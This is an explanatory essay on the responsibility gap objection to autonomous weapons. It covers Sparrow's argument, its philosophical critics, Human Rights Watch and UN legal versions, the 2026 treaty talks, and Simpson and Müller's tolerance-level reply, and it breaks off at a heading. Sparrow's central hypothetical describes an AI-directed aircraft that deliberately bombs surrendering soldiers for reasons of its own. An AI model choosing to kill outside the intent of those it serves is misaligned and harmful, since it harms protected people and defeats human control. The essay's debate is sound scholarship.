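# The responsibility gap argument against killer robots and its critics

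## Robert Sparrow's argument of 2007 that no one could be held responsible

The responsibility gap argument is a moral objection to autonomous weapon systems, which campaigners call killer robots. Once someone has activated them, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, defines them in nearly the same way, as weapons and other components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to the argument, it is wrong to fight with such a weapon because it could kill people it should have spared and leave no one who could fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, set this out in *Killer Robots* (2007), and a UN rapporteur and Human Rights Watch later turned it into a legal argument.

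"Responsible" has several senses here. People are causally responsible for a death if their acts helped to bring it about, legally responsible if a court can convict them or make them pay for it, and morally responsible if the death counts as their doing in a way that opens them to moral judgment. Moral responsibility includes both answerability and blameworthiness, and a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. People are answerable if they owe others an explanation and justification of what they did, whether or not they were at fault. They are blameworthy if they deserve blame because they did something they should not have done and have no excuse. A driver who hits a child that ran into the road owes the parents an explanation but may deserve no blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with robot swarms, likewise lists the lack of anyone to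 blame and the lack of anyone who can explain a decision as separate gaps.

Sparrow's argument belongs to jus in bello, the part of just war theory about how armies may fight a war, whatever their reasons for fighting it. The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. Matthias assumed that people are responsible only for what they control. Suppose a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. No one is responsible, and society bears the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain since landing. The technician gave no command that caused the fall, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained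 on Mars. Matthias thought that such cases were becoming more common and that giving up the machines was not realistic. For weapons, a responsibility gap is a case in which a machine does harm and no one is morally responsible for it, but a person who had done the same would have been. The last condition excludes bad luck, such as the accident in the sandstorm.

### The surrendering soldiers

When Sparrow wrote, the US Army was planning a partly robotic force for 2012. He listed munitions that already looked for their own targets, or soon would, including one designed to search 33 square miles and choose between three warhead settings. He did not think such weapons raised new moral questions, and focused instead on later machines that would act for reasons of their own. These machines would have internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and would revise them from experience,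 so their behaviour would be hard to predict but not random.

In Sparrow's central case, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the system did this deliberately. The targeting worked, the orders were clear, and the system had full knowledge of the situation. It also had reasons. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or the bombing would frighten enemy troops looking on, or the system wanted to avenge robot comrades. Sparrow adds in a note that the machine need not literally think in such human terms, since an observer could read these reasons into a calculation that weighs factors such as friendly casualties and enemy morale. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI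 does it.

The stipulation matters because if a sensor had failed, the deaths would be an accident or the maker's fault, and armies have long known how to deal with both. Sparrow wants a case that looks like a crime, so he describes the machine as something that decides. Some of his critics dispute that description.

Sparrow holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can bear moral and legal responsibility for the deaths of enemies, and above all for those of civilians. One reason is that respect for the people killed requires it. To kill them when no one will take responsibility for the decision is to treat them "like vermin", he writes, and their relatives have a right to learn who is responsible and what the reasons were. The other reason is that without this condition, courts could not prosecute war crimes and armies would fight with less restraint.

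These grounds require different kinds of responsibility. Relatives who want reasons need someone answerable, while a prosecutor needs someone blameworthy. Sparrow does not distinguish the two, which matters because a reply to him can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. But he rules out any weapon whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills.

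Put as steps, the argument is:

1. It is wrong to use a kind of weapon if, typically, no one can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, neither its programmers nor the officer who deploys it can fairly bear responsibility for those deaths.
3. The weapon cannot bear responsibility either, because no one can punish it.
4. There are no other candidates.
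5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

### Programmer, commander, machine

The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes over the responsibility by using it anyway. More importantly, a system that learns may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow says that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

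Armies prefer to hold the officer who ordered the system into action responsible, on the grounds that the officer knew the weapon might go wrong and accepted the risk. Sparrow objects that an order influences what an autonomous machine does without determining it, so the officer may be blamed for choices that the machine made. He argues that this becomes more likely as machines become more autonomous, until at some point it is no longer fair to blame the officer at all, but he gives no test for where that point lies.

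Sparrow finally considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He reasons that to be morally responsible is to be a proper object of blame and therefore of punishment, so it makes no sense to call something guilty if people cannot even imagine punishing it. (A murderer who has fled abroad can still be called guilty, since punishment would still be appropriate.) One can imagine a court docking a robot's wages, if it earned any, or ordering its confinement or destruction for worse offences. But such measures are punishment only if they produce the right response, and on the accounts of punishment that Sparrow finds most plausible, that response is suffering. He thinks that retribution requires suffering and that deterrence seems to, but he leaves the matter open for rehabilitation.

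Only some kinds of suffering would count as punishment. Telling a grieving relative that the robot's gears are short of oil would not help. Sparrow asks what people would feel if they punished the robot and then discovered that it was innocent and another aircraft had dropped the bomb. If the punishment was real, they would feel that they had seriously wronged the robot and owed it recompense. Such a machine would be a moral person and could answer for its crimes. But its destruction in battle would then matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would have lost its reason for building it. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever become a moral person.

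Sparrow argues that a machine could be too autonomous for its commander to be responsible for what it does, yet not enough of a person to be responsible itself. He uses child soldiers to show that this is possible. Children choose and act, and their commanders do not control them, yet they do not fully understand the moral significance of what they do and it is not appropriate to punish them. Being reliable is not the same as being controlled, since a child assassin might be more likely than a bomb dropped from high altitude to kill a particular enemy and could still do something else. Sparrow sees a range with fuzzy edges between plain tools and full moral agents, and he expects military robots to enter it and stay there for the foreseeable future. Critics have disputed the comparison, but he stood by it. In an interview for *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots* (2010), he added that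 even the person who conscripts the children seems responsible for conscripting them rather than for what they do in battle.

Sparrow's 2007 paper ends with a dilemma: if an army holds the commanding officer responsible whatever happens, it risks punishing officers for acts they could not control, but if it doesn't, it wrongs the people its weapons kill, because no one will answer for their deaths. He concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical. In 2010 he was slightly more accommodating, saying that armies must either reject the weapons and keep a human in the loop or impose strict liability (liability without fault) on some human being, even at the risk of unfairness.

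The manager of the US Army's programme assured Sparrow that a person would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow agrees that keeping a human in the loop would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts, for military reasons, that it would last. The time available for a decision, especially in air combat, is becoming too short for a person. An enemy can jam or destroy the communications link to the operator. Once one country has weapons that work without the link, its rivals have a strong incentive to get them too. By 2010 Sparrow was calling the promise of a permanent human in the loop a "politically expedient fiction".

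Having a human make the final decision does not settle every question of responsibility. A fighter pilot who sees icons marked friend or foe depends on the software that drew them, and if the software is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for shooting. This smaller point has held up at least as well as the forecast. In March 2026 the Indian news site ThePrint still described the AI-assisted weapons in the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, and the UN experts' draft proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control" for weapons with more autonomy.

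### What "autonomous" has to mean

Much of the later debate depends on a concession Sparrow makes. He allows that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is hard to predict, using it is like firing long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who gives the order accepts that risk and is responsible for the people they kill. So unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap. Step 2 requires a stronger kind of autonomy, in which the machine really chooses and the choice is not its commander's.

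Sparrow argues that there is more to autonomy than unpredictability, since people expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones. If autonomy were mere unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be worse at hitting what its users intend. This is a fair point about what people mean by the word, but it does not establish that any machine has the further property. Sparrow does not claim that it does. He says that the sense in which the machine "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious", and he sets free will aside as too large a topic. The point about reliability is also awkward for his argument, because a commander has a better idea of what a more reliable weapon will do, and that ordinarily makes a person more responsible for the result.

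In the 2010 interview, Sparrow clarified the scope of his argument by distinguishing robots that themselves decide to kill from remotely piloted drones, whose operators do the killing, and from robots that react automatically to their surroundings. He compared the automatic kind to a landmine, however sophisticated its computer, as long as the machine plainly lacks consciousness and volition. Whoever laid the mine, gave the order or designed it is responsible for its victims. In 2007 he had described mines as weapons with which no one takes responsibility for who dies, which fits his argument less well. Only a robot that itself decides to kill raises his problem, and he thought no military robot of the time came anywhere near that.

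A weapon can therefore meet the UN experts' definition and still count as a landmine by Sparrow's own standards. His argument counts against all autonomous weapons only if they are agents in a sense that the definition does not require. By 2016 he suspected this himself.

### Three ways to fill the gap

The philosopher Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that a machine which makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them is an incoherent idea. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights, so that making it fight could wrong it. If it is not a moral agent, which is Robillard's own view, responsibility falls only on the people who built and used it, each to the extent that they knew or should have known of the harm and could have acted otherwise. He thinks of the weapon as an institution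 in physical form, and sees no moral difference between a decision procedure run on a computer and one carried out by an office full of workers. In a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he writes that any remaining harm nobody could have foreseen is a genuine accident, morally like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly argues that Sparrow's commander is responsible, because the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that a weapon acting on its own might err.

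Sparrow can answer the charge of incoherence with his example of child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes decisions without being fully responsible for them, and this is easy to understand. Robillard's appeal to proportion even brings back the original problem, since if a machine bore a third of the responsibility and no one could punish it, no one could be held responsible for that third. A commander can also foresee that something may go wrong without foreseeing the massacre of prisoners. Sparrow could say that the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not for the killing, as he said of the person who conscripts children.

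Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers gives no reason to think that a targeting system resembles them. He and Robillard hardly disagree about the robots of 2010. A reader objected under Robillard's post that so many people contribute to each attack that it may be very difficult to identify the ones to judge. This is a real problem, but Sparrow himself counts it among the familiar troubles of large organisations at war.

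Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), concede much more to Sparrow, accepting for the sake of argument that the machine is autonomous, that punishing it is meaningless and that its programmers are not at fault. But they deny step 4. They argue that a president or general could sign a "blank check", publicly accepting, before any robot goes into action, the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. The signatory needs no causal link to the atrocity beyond the agreement itself. Consent is supposed to make the arrangement fair, since the person knows that the robots are unpredictable, signs freely, and gets the prestige of high office in return. (If someone forces the signature, that person is responsible instead.) Their model is a ship's captain, who takes the blame for the crew's misdeeds as part of the job. If no one will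 sign, they think the robots should not be deployed.

This largely answers Sparrow's worry about the officer, who can hardly complain of a risk knowingly accepted. It also serves his concern with consequences, since a leader who expects punishment has reason to be careful. It does less for his concern with respect, because the relatives of the dead soldiers wanted to know both who is responsible and why it happened. The signatory can explain why the army sent the robots but knows no more than anyone else about why they bombed men who were surrendering.

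A person can also agree to bear the consequences of an act without becoming blameworthy for it. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, but is not to blame for the default. The captain is an imperfect model for the same reason, because there is also a guilty sailor to blame. Champagne and Tonkens foresee the objection that their scheme is good policy but not a proper moral link between a person and a robot's act. They reply that the objection assumes a person must have caused an act to be responsible for it, and that we need not accept this assumption. That reply seems too quick, because Sparrow's dilemma is about whether a person can deserve blame for an act in which they had no part.

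The remaining possibility is to deny step 3. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argues that a robot can deserve blame without being able to suffer. A robot that has to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, and to improve it must respond to human criticism. In what the essay calls "machine guilt", the robot represents that it did wrong and how seriously, then revises how it ranks such acts in future. Blame serves to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, and such a robot could do so, at least within the narrow field for which its makers trained it. People could then disable or destroy the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. The essay calls this punishment*, with an asterisk, because it does the robot no serious harm and so is not strictly punishment. It could still deter, teach and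 restore trust. Because the robot feels nothing, there would still be a reason to send it to war in place of a soldier.

The essay also anticipates Sparrow's objection that there is no punishment without suffering. It replies that pain is useful in punishing people because it gets them to improve, and that it is even better if a robot improves without pain. It adds that merely wanting to see the wrongdoer hurt is not a respectable reason for punishing anyone. As evidence that people would readily adopt the practice, the essay cites an experiment in which a robot judge cheated people of a win in a game. 65 per cent of them thought the robot at least somewhat accountable, while none thought the same of a vending machine. But hidden experimenters were operating the robot, so the result is evidence of what people are ready to feel, and hardly any evidence of what a robot deserves.

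Sparrow would probably say that "machine guilt" is just a moral name for a repair procedure. The essay partly concedes this when it allows that engineers could instead build robots to revise themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong, without any punishing*. Champagne and Tonkens had already objected to an earlier proposal to reprogram violent robots, on the grounds that a correction makes the next atrocity less likely but does nothing about the one that has happened. That objection is decisive for retributivists, who think that the guilty deserve to suffer. Someone who values punishment only for its effects has much less reason to object, and might fairly ask Sparrow why step 3 needed suffering.

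## How a UN rapporteur and Human Rights Watch made it a legal argument, 2012 to 2026

In November 2012, five years after Sparrow's paper, Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School called for a treaty to ban "fully autonomous weapons" before any army had them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) mainly objects that such weapons could not obey the laws of war, because they could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether the expected harm to civilians outweighed the military gain. It discusses accountability later and more briefly, arguing that it would be hard to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer legally responsible for what a robot did, and that the law would then deter fewer crimes and offer victims less justice.

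These are nearly the same candidates Sparrow considered, but he asked whom people could fairly hold responsible, while the lawyers asked whom a court could convict or order to pay. An accountability gap exists when a court can't convict anyone or order anyone to pay. Either gap can exist without the other. A court can make a company pay for an accident that was nobody's fault, and a general who deserves blame may be beyond the reach of any court.

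### Heyns and the two vacuums

The argument reached the UN the following spring. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council on unlawful killing. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, assumed that robots are not moral agents and that nobody can meaningfully hold them responsible. He then listed the people who might be responsible instead: programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders.

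Heyns first considered commanders, since armies traditionally look for criminal responsibility within their own ranks. Commanders can be liable for the crimes of human subordinates, who, like robots, are autonomous, but only if they knew or should have known what was coming. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough for that. He had similar doubts about civil damages. Courts had hardly tested product liability on robots, no single person would understand how all the components interacted, and victims would have to sue from abroad, often without the money to do it.

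Heyns concluded that if every candidate for responsibility is inappropriate or impractical, there will be a "responsibility vacuum" and anyone can use these weapons with impunity. He argued that a weapon whose nature makes responsibility impossible should count as "unethical and unlawful as an abhorrent weapon". In the footnote to that sentence he cites Sparrow's paper and a chapter on robot ethics, but no treaty or judgment, so his support for this legal claim is philosophical. The nearest thing to a legal basis elsewhere in his report is the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war, which he reads as prohibiting weapons that offend the public conscience.

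Heyns did not say that the condition was met, and he listed several ways to avoid the vacuum. States could assign responsibility in advance as a condition of using the weapons, much as Champagne and Tonkens proposed with their blank check. They could install recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use, whoever had died. The footage might show relatives what happened, but it would not give prosecutors anyone to charge. States could also split responsibility among the candidates, amend the rules on command responsibility, or rely more on state responsibility, though this last option would not help with armed groups.

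Heyns also warned of a vacuum of moral responsibility, which none of these measures would fill. He thought it might be wrong to let the weapons decide whom to kill, even among enemy soldiers, and even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average, because a human being ought to make that decision and take responsibility for each life lost. He compared this with the reluctance of legal systems to try people in their absence, and cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to kill. Sparrow was concerned with who could be held responsible after a killing, whereas Heyns objected here that no one had deliberated before it. This objection does not depend on the accountability gap, since it would apply even if a court could trace every wrongful death to a guilty officer.

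Heyns called for a moratorium and left the question of a permanent ban open, which fits the conditional form of his argument. He asked every state to suspend at least the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until there was an international framework, and he asked for a panel of experts to report within a year.

### Who could stand trial

In November 2013, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on these weapons. They were parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), also published with the Harvard clinic, came out just before another of these meetings and tries to show that Heyns's condition is met. Its lead author, Bonnie Docherty,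 told the press that without accountability there would be no deterrence, retribution or social condemnation, as Common Dreams (2015) reported. Sparrow had similar grounds, but Docherty added legal duties: the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, or war crimes, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy.

A crime normally consists of an act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). A robot could carry out the act part of a war crime, such as killing a surrendering soldier, but it has no intentions of its own and so no guilty mind. Human Rights Watch calls such a deed a "criminal act", which is slightly misleading, because on its own analysis the robot has committed no crime.

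Direct responsibility falls on those who carry out, plan or order a crime. The robot cannot be a defendant, because it lacks a guilty mind, international courts try only human beings, and no one can punish it (here Human Rights Watch cites Sparrow). The person who deployed it is directly liable only if they used it intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians. The officer in Sparrow's example had no such intention, so a court would presumably acquit. Even when someone did intend a crime, the operator and the programmers could blame each other.

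Command responsibility looks more promising because it applies to people who did not do the deed themselves. It makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to using it here:

1. There is no underlying crime. A superior is liable only if the subordinate committed a complete offence, and a robot cannot.
2. The commander may not know. The law requires actual knowledge or information alarming enough to call for an inquiry, and a commander who has received no such information has no duty to go looking for it.
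3. The commander cannot punish a robot and may be unable to stop it, because it acts too fast or the communications link is down.
4. The commander may lack effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish. Formal authority is not enough.

The first obstacle is enough by itself, and the others matter only if a court or legislature sets it aside. The fourth adds little to the third because both depend on the same facts about speed and broken links.

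A human pilot who massacres prisoners can stand trial even if no superior could have foreseen it. Because of the knowledge requirement, no one can stand trial for a robot's massacre until the commander has had some warning, and in the meantime the robot could commit another. How long this period lasts depends on what counts as warning. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's record would put a commander on notice about that robot only or about every robot of the same make, and whether mistaking civilians for soldiers would also be a warning about disproportionate attacks. It leaves these questions open, but there is a case for a broad answer, because a fault in shared software is strong evidence about every machine that runs it, while one soldier's crime is weak evidence about the rest of the army. If courts reasoned this way, a single massacre might put commanders on notice about a whole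 fleet.

### Suing the army or the manufacturer

Civil courts do not require a guilty mind, and negligence is often enough. Human Rights Watch examines mainly US law, because American courts have a reputation for being friendly to plaintiffs and American companies are among the leaders in the technology. It argues that victims who could not win there would be unlikely to win elsewhere.

The US government is immune from civil suits except where it has waived its immunity, and the waiver does not cover policy choices, wartime combat or claims that arise abroad. A strike by an autonomous weapon in a foreign war could fall under all three exceptions. The combat exception has already protected the government from a suit by the heirs of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. The maker of the air-defence weapon was immune for the same reason.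 Contractors have another defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the contractor did not conceal a known danger.

But a human crew shot down Flight 655, and the families' case would have been no stronger or weaker against a robot's owner. The precedent supports a complaint about how little civilians can recover for any wartime attack, which is no reason to prefer soldiers to machines. The criminal part of the argument does not have this weakness, because a soldier who murders prisoners can go to prison.

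Product liability raises problems that do relate to autonomy. To prove a manufacturing defect, plaintiffs must show that the product did not work as designed. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills civilians, because the laws of war permit some incidental killing of civilians in a proportionate attack, and the weapon may have worked exactly as intended. Plaintiffs can instead argue that the design was defective. One test is whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, but American courts have found even cruise control too complicated for this test. Under another test, courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits. Plaintiffs would need expensive experts, and at first there would be few similar weapons for comparison.

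A no-fault scheme would avoid all this. Victims would prove only that they had been harmed, and the government that used the weapon would pay, as happens with some vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to it, and objects that payment without fault neither condemns anyone nor does much to deter. It concludes that states should prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law. It does not trust regulation. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at a military target alone in the desert, and armies then used them widely in populated areas. (The case for regulation is the subject of Simpson and Müller's reply of 2016 that fair risk is the real question.)

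### How much depends on present law

Part of the gap follows from how Human Rights Watch defines a fully autonomous weapon. The definition covers only weapons without meaningful human control, which excludes any weapon whose operator can effectively review and veto its strikes. Unsurprisingly, the commander of a weapon that fits this definition lacks knowledge and control. But a commander can still have a good deal of knowledge and control when using a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further intervention, if the commander knows how it behaves and has confined it to a small area and one type of target.

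Two of Human Rights Watch's claims are also in tension. It predicts that these weapons will have great, perhaps insurmountable, difficulty telling civilians from combatants. Yet in discussing direct responsibility, it says that an operator is unlikely to have foreseen that the weapon would kill civilians. An officer who has read the first claim and sends the weapon into a town can hardly say that civilian deaths were unforeseeable. So the more obviously unsafe the weapons are, the smaller the accountability gap, at least for people who deploy them near civilians.

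The appeal to existing legal duties is also weaker than it looks. States must prosecute war crimes, but if no one had a guilty mind, there may have been no war crime to prosecute. The right to a remedy is broader because it includes reparations, which a state could provide without convicting anyone.

Existing law can also change. Human Rights Watch can hardly object to this, since a ban would itself be new law. It objects that new schemes would only provide compensation, which is a fair point against no-fault payments but not against a new or broader criminal offence. In a 2016 book chapter, Neha Jain, a scholar of international criminal law, examined what criminal law might do. One doctrine treats a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent, such as a small child, as the real perpetrator. It fits an officer who deliberately uses a robot to murder, because it does not require the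 robot to have committed a crime. It does not cover an officer who never intended the killing. For that officer, Jain considered the lower fault standards of recklessness and negligence. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, it accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. A court that followed this ruling could convict an officer for deploying a robot recklessly. It would not have to treat the robot as a subordinate, so none of the four obstacles would arise. (Himmelreich made a similar moral argument in 2019, replying that commanders answer for the risk they take.) Recklessness would not cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the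 weapon still killed the wrong people. Convicting someone in those cases would be unfair in the way Sparrow feared.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, addressed this remaining case in a 2016 article. She accepted that an autonomous weapon might seriously violate the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, leaving no one to prosecute. In domestic law, the same injury can be both a crime, which the state punishes, and a tort, for which the wrongdoer pays the victim. Crootof proposed that international law should have "war torts" alongside war crimes, so that states would be liable for serious violations by their weapons whether or not any individual was at fault.

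Her proposal builds on Human Rights Watch's concession that it would be relatively easy to assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon. *Mind the Gap* sets state responsibility aside because its subject is personal accountability, even though the state chooses, tests and buys the weapons and is therefore well placed to make them safer. A finding that a state had violated the laws of war would also establish that it had done wrong, which a vaccine-style payment does not. It would still not satisfy a retributivist, because it would not punish anyone.

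But assigning responsibility to a state is easier than making it pay. Human Rights Watch notes that the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that states are immune from civil suits in one another's courts, even over serious violations of the laws of war. Victims usually depend on their own government to press a claim. Iran did so over Flight 655, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability. War torts would need a better mechanism, which states would have to agree to create. In 2022 Crootof extended her proposal to civilian harm from all weapons, arguing that the laws of war leave most victims of lawful attacks without a remedy too.

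### The treaty talks to December 2026

Human Rights Watch still holds that there is an accountability gap, but now gives the argument less prominence. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) includes it in the last of six objections from human rights law. The argument now focuses on AI systems that choose targets by "black box" processes, since it is hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand. Human Rights Watch has also changed its demand, and now wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapon systems which target people or inherently lack meaningful human control, and regulates the rest. This is less of a retreat than it seems, because the weapons it wanted to ban in 2015 were by definition those without such control.

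The proposed regulations would require systems to be predictable, and operators to understand how they work and be able to intervene. They would also limit where, when and against what a system could operate. A commander working under these rules would have much of the knowledge and control that Human Rights Watch found missing in 2015. The treaty would thus narrow the responsibility gap mainly by restricting armies to weapons whose users a court could judge.

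The UN experts' draft took a similar approach. Docherty urged states to keep paragraph 36 of the draft in a statement she delivered on 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Under that paragraph, a "responsible chain of command" would oversee the weapon so that a human could assess whether an attack was lawful. It would be possible to deactivate the weapon, and only a human could change its targets. Docherty also wanted to keep provisions elsewhere in the draft for systems to be traceable and explainable, and for "measures to promote accountability".

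Days later, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' resistance had put agreement in doubt. The experts still adopted a final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as falling short of the experts' progress but enough to start treaty negotiations.

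That decision fell to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November. Halfway through, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states favoured binding rules. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November the text no longer committed states to a treaty, only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

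The states adopted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status are still open. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Løvold thinks governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Human Rights Watch had recommended in 2025 that they negotiate in a forum that decides by vote.

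## Simpson and Müller's reply of 2016 that fair risk is the real question

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued against a ban on killer robots while the UN's first expert meetings were considering one. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015; in print 2016), they hold that a just war does not require someone to blame for every wrongful death. They think it matters more whether the weapons spread the risk of death fairly.

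Earlier defenders of killer robots had mostly argued that the robots would save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, argued that armies may use robots if they would kill fewer people than human soldiers do. This argument could not persuade Sparrow, because just war theory does not decide who may be killed by the total number of deaths, and so forbids a general to massacre ten civilians to save eleven. Simpson and Müller accept this restriction and try to show that it still allows robots to kill.

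### Joseph Kony and the learner driver

Sparrow compares the robot with a child soldier, and Simpson and Müller agree that children can leave a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, no one was fully responsible for it.

But no adult had armed those boys, whereas Joseph Kony armed the children in his Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in Uganda and neighbouring countries that abducted children and made them fight. He put them under extreme duress and led them into attacks likely to result in unjust killings. Simpson and Müller hold him responsible for those killings, along with the adult lieutenants who helped him. Kony wanted the killings and Sparrow's officer did not, but they reply that negligence is enough for responsibility. Someone who gives a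 learner the car keys and lets them drive off alone is responsible for a crash, even if the learner can almost drive. An army that sends out a nearly autonomous robot is in the same position, and Simpson and Müller expect the blame usually to reach senior officers and politicians.

The learner driver example also counts against Sparrow's later claim that whoever conscripts children is responsible only for conscripting them, because the danger of a crash made it wrong to hand over the keys.

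The example does not fully apply to robots, though. Letting learners drive alone is negligent because they have not passed a test. Once they pass, they become responsible for their own driving. A robot can pass a test too, but passing does not make it responsible for anything. If a regulator has licensed the robot and an officer uses it as instructed, perhaps nobody has been negligent, and then the comparison with Kony does not identify anyone to blame.

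### The tolerance level

For cases like that, Simpson and Müller turn to engineering. No one can build a bridge that withstands everything, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be, taking into account its building cost, its value, the likely harm from a collapse and who would suffer that harm. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. A bridge might have to stand for 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, through earthquakes of magnitude 5, under vehicles of up to 5 tons.

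If the bridge collapses, the tolerance level helps settle who is to blame. It may be a driver who took a 7-ton truck across, or an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete, probably together with the inspector who approved the work. If the legal standard was too lax and the engineer had no reason to know it, the responsibility is public. But if the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, no one is to blame, because building it to withstand such a flood would have been wasteful.

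It takes figures for many patients to judge whether a drug is safe enough, so a single bad outcome does not show whether anyone failed. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, and a patient called Andy has them. If the drug meets that standard, the company does not deserve blame. It is still responsible in a weaker sense, because it knowingly sells a drug that can cause hallucinations, and it may owe Andy compensation.

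Simpson and Müller call a failure "inside" the tolerance level if someone was required to prevent it, and "outside" if no one was. The great flood is outside, and so are Andy's hallucinations if the drug is safe enough overall. These terms are easy to misread because they reverse the usual usage, in which an error "within tolerance" is small enough to accept.

A robot's tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only combatants. Public authorities would have to set and enforce this standard, engineers would have to build robots that meet it, and commanders would have to use each robot only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who fails to do their part without an excuse is to blame for the resulting civilian deaths. But suppose it is morally permissible to use a robot that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants (the figure is only an illustration). If everyone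 has done their part, no one is to blame for that civilian's death.

The civilian still had a right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller borrow the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Anyone who acts against a right infringes it, but they violate it only if they ought not to have acted that way. If it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, whoever turns it infringes that one worker's right without violating it. Simpson and Müller think that some killings by robots could also infringe a right without violating it.

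Simpson and Müller therefore accept a responsibility gap, but it differs from Sparrow's. Sparrow's gap requires a machine with enough of a will to relieve its commander of responsibility, and they suspect that such a gap begins when a machine can choose its own ends. Their gap can arise even with an automatic lift, which has only the ends its programmers gave it and occasionally fails. It is also only a lack of anyone to blame. By their reasoning, an army resembles the drug company because it knowingly uses a product that will sometimes kill the wrong people, so it should have to explain itself and perhaps pay. The relatives in Sparrow's example would then have someone answerable to them, although his prosecutor would have no one to charge.

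Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, adds that robots would keep digital records, which would make it easier than it is in war today to establish who did what. He expects fewer unexplained killings as a result. He concedes that a weapon that frequently killed people with no one responsible would be unacceptable.

### Four ways to share a risk

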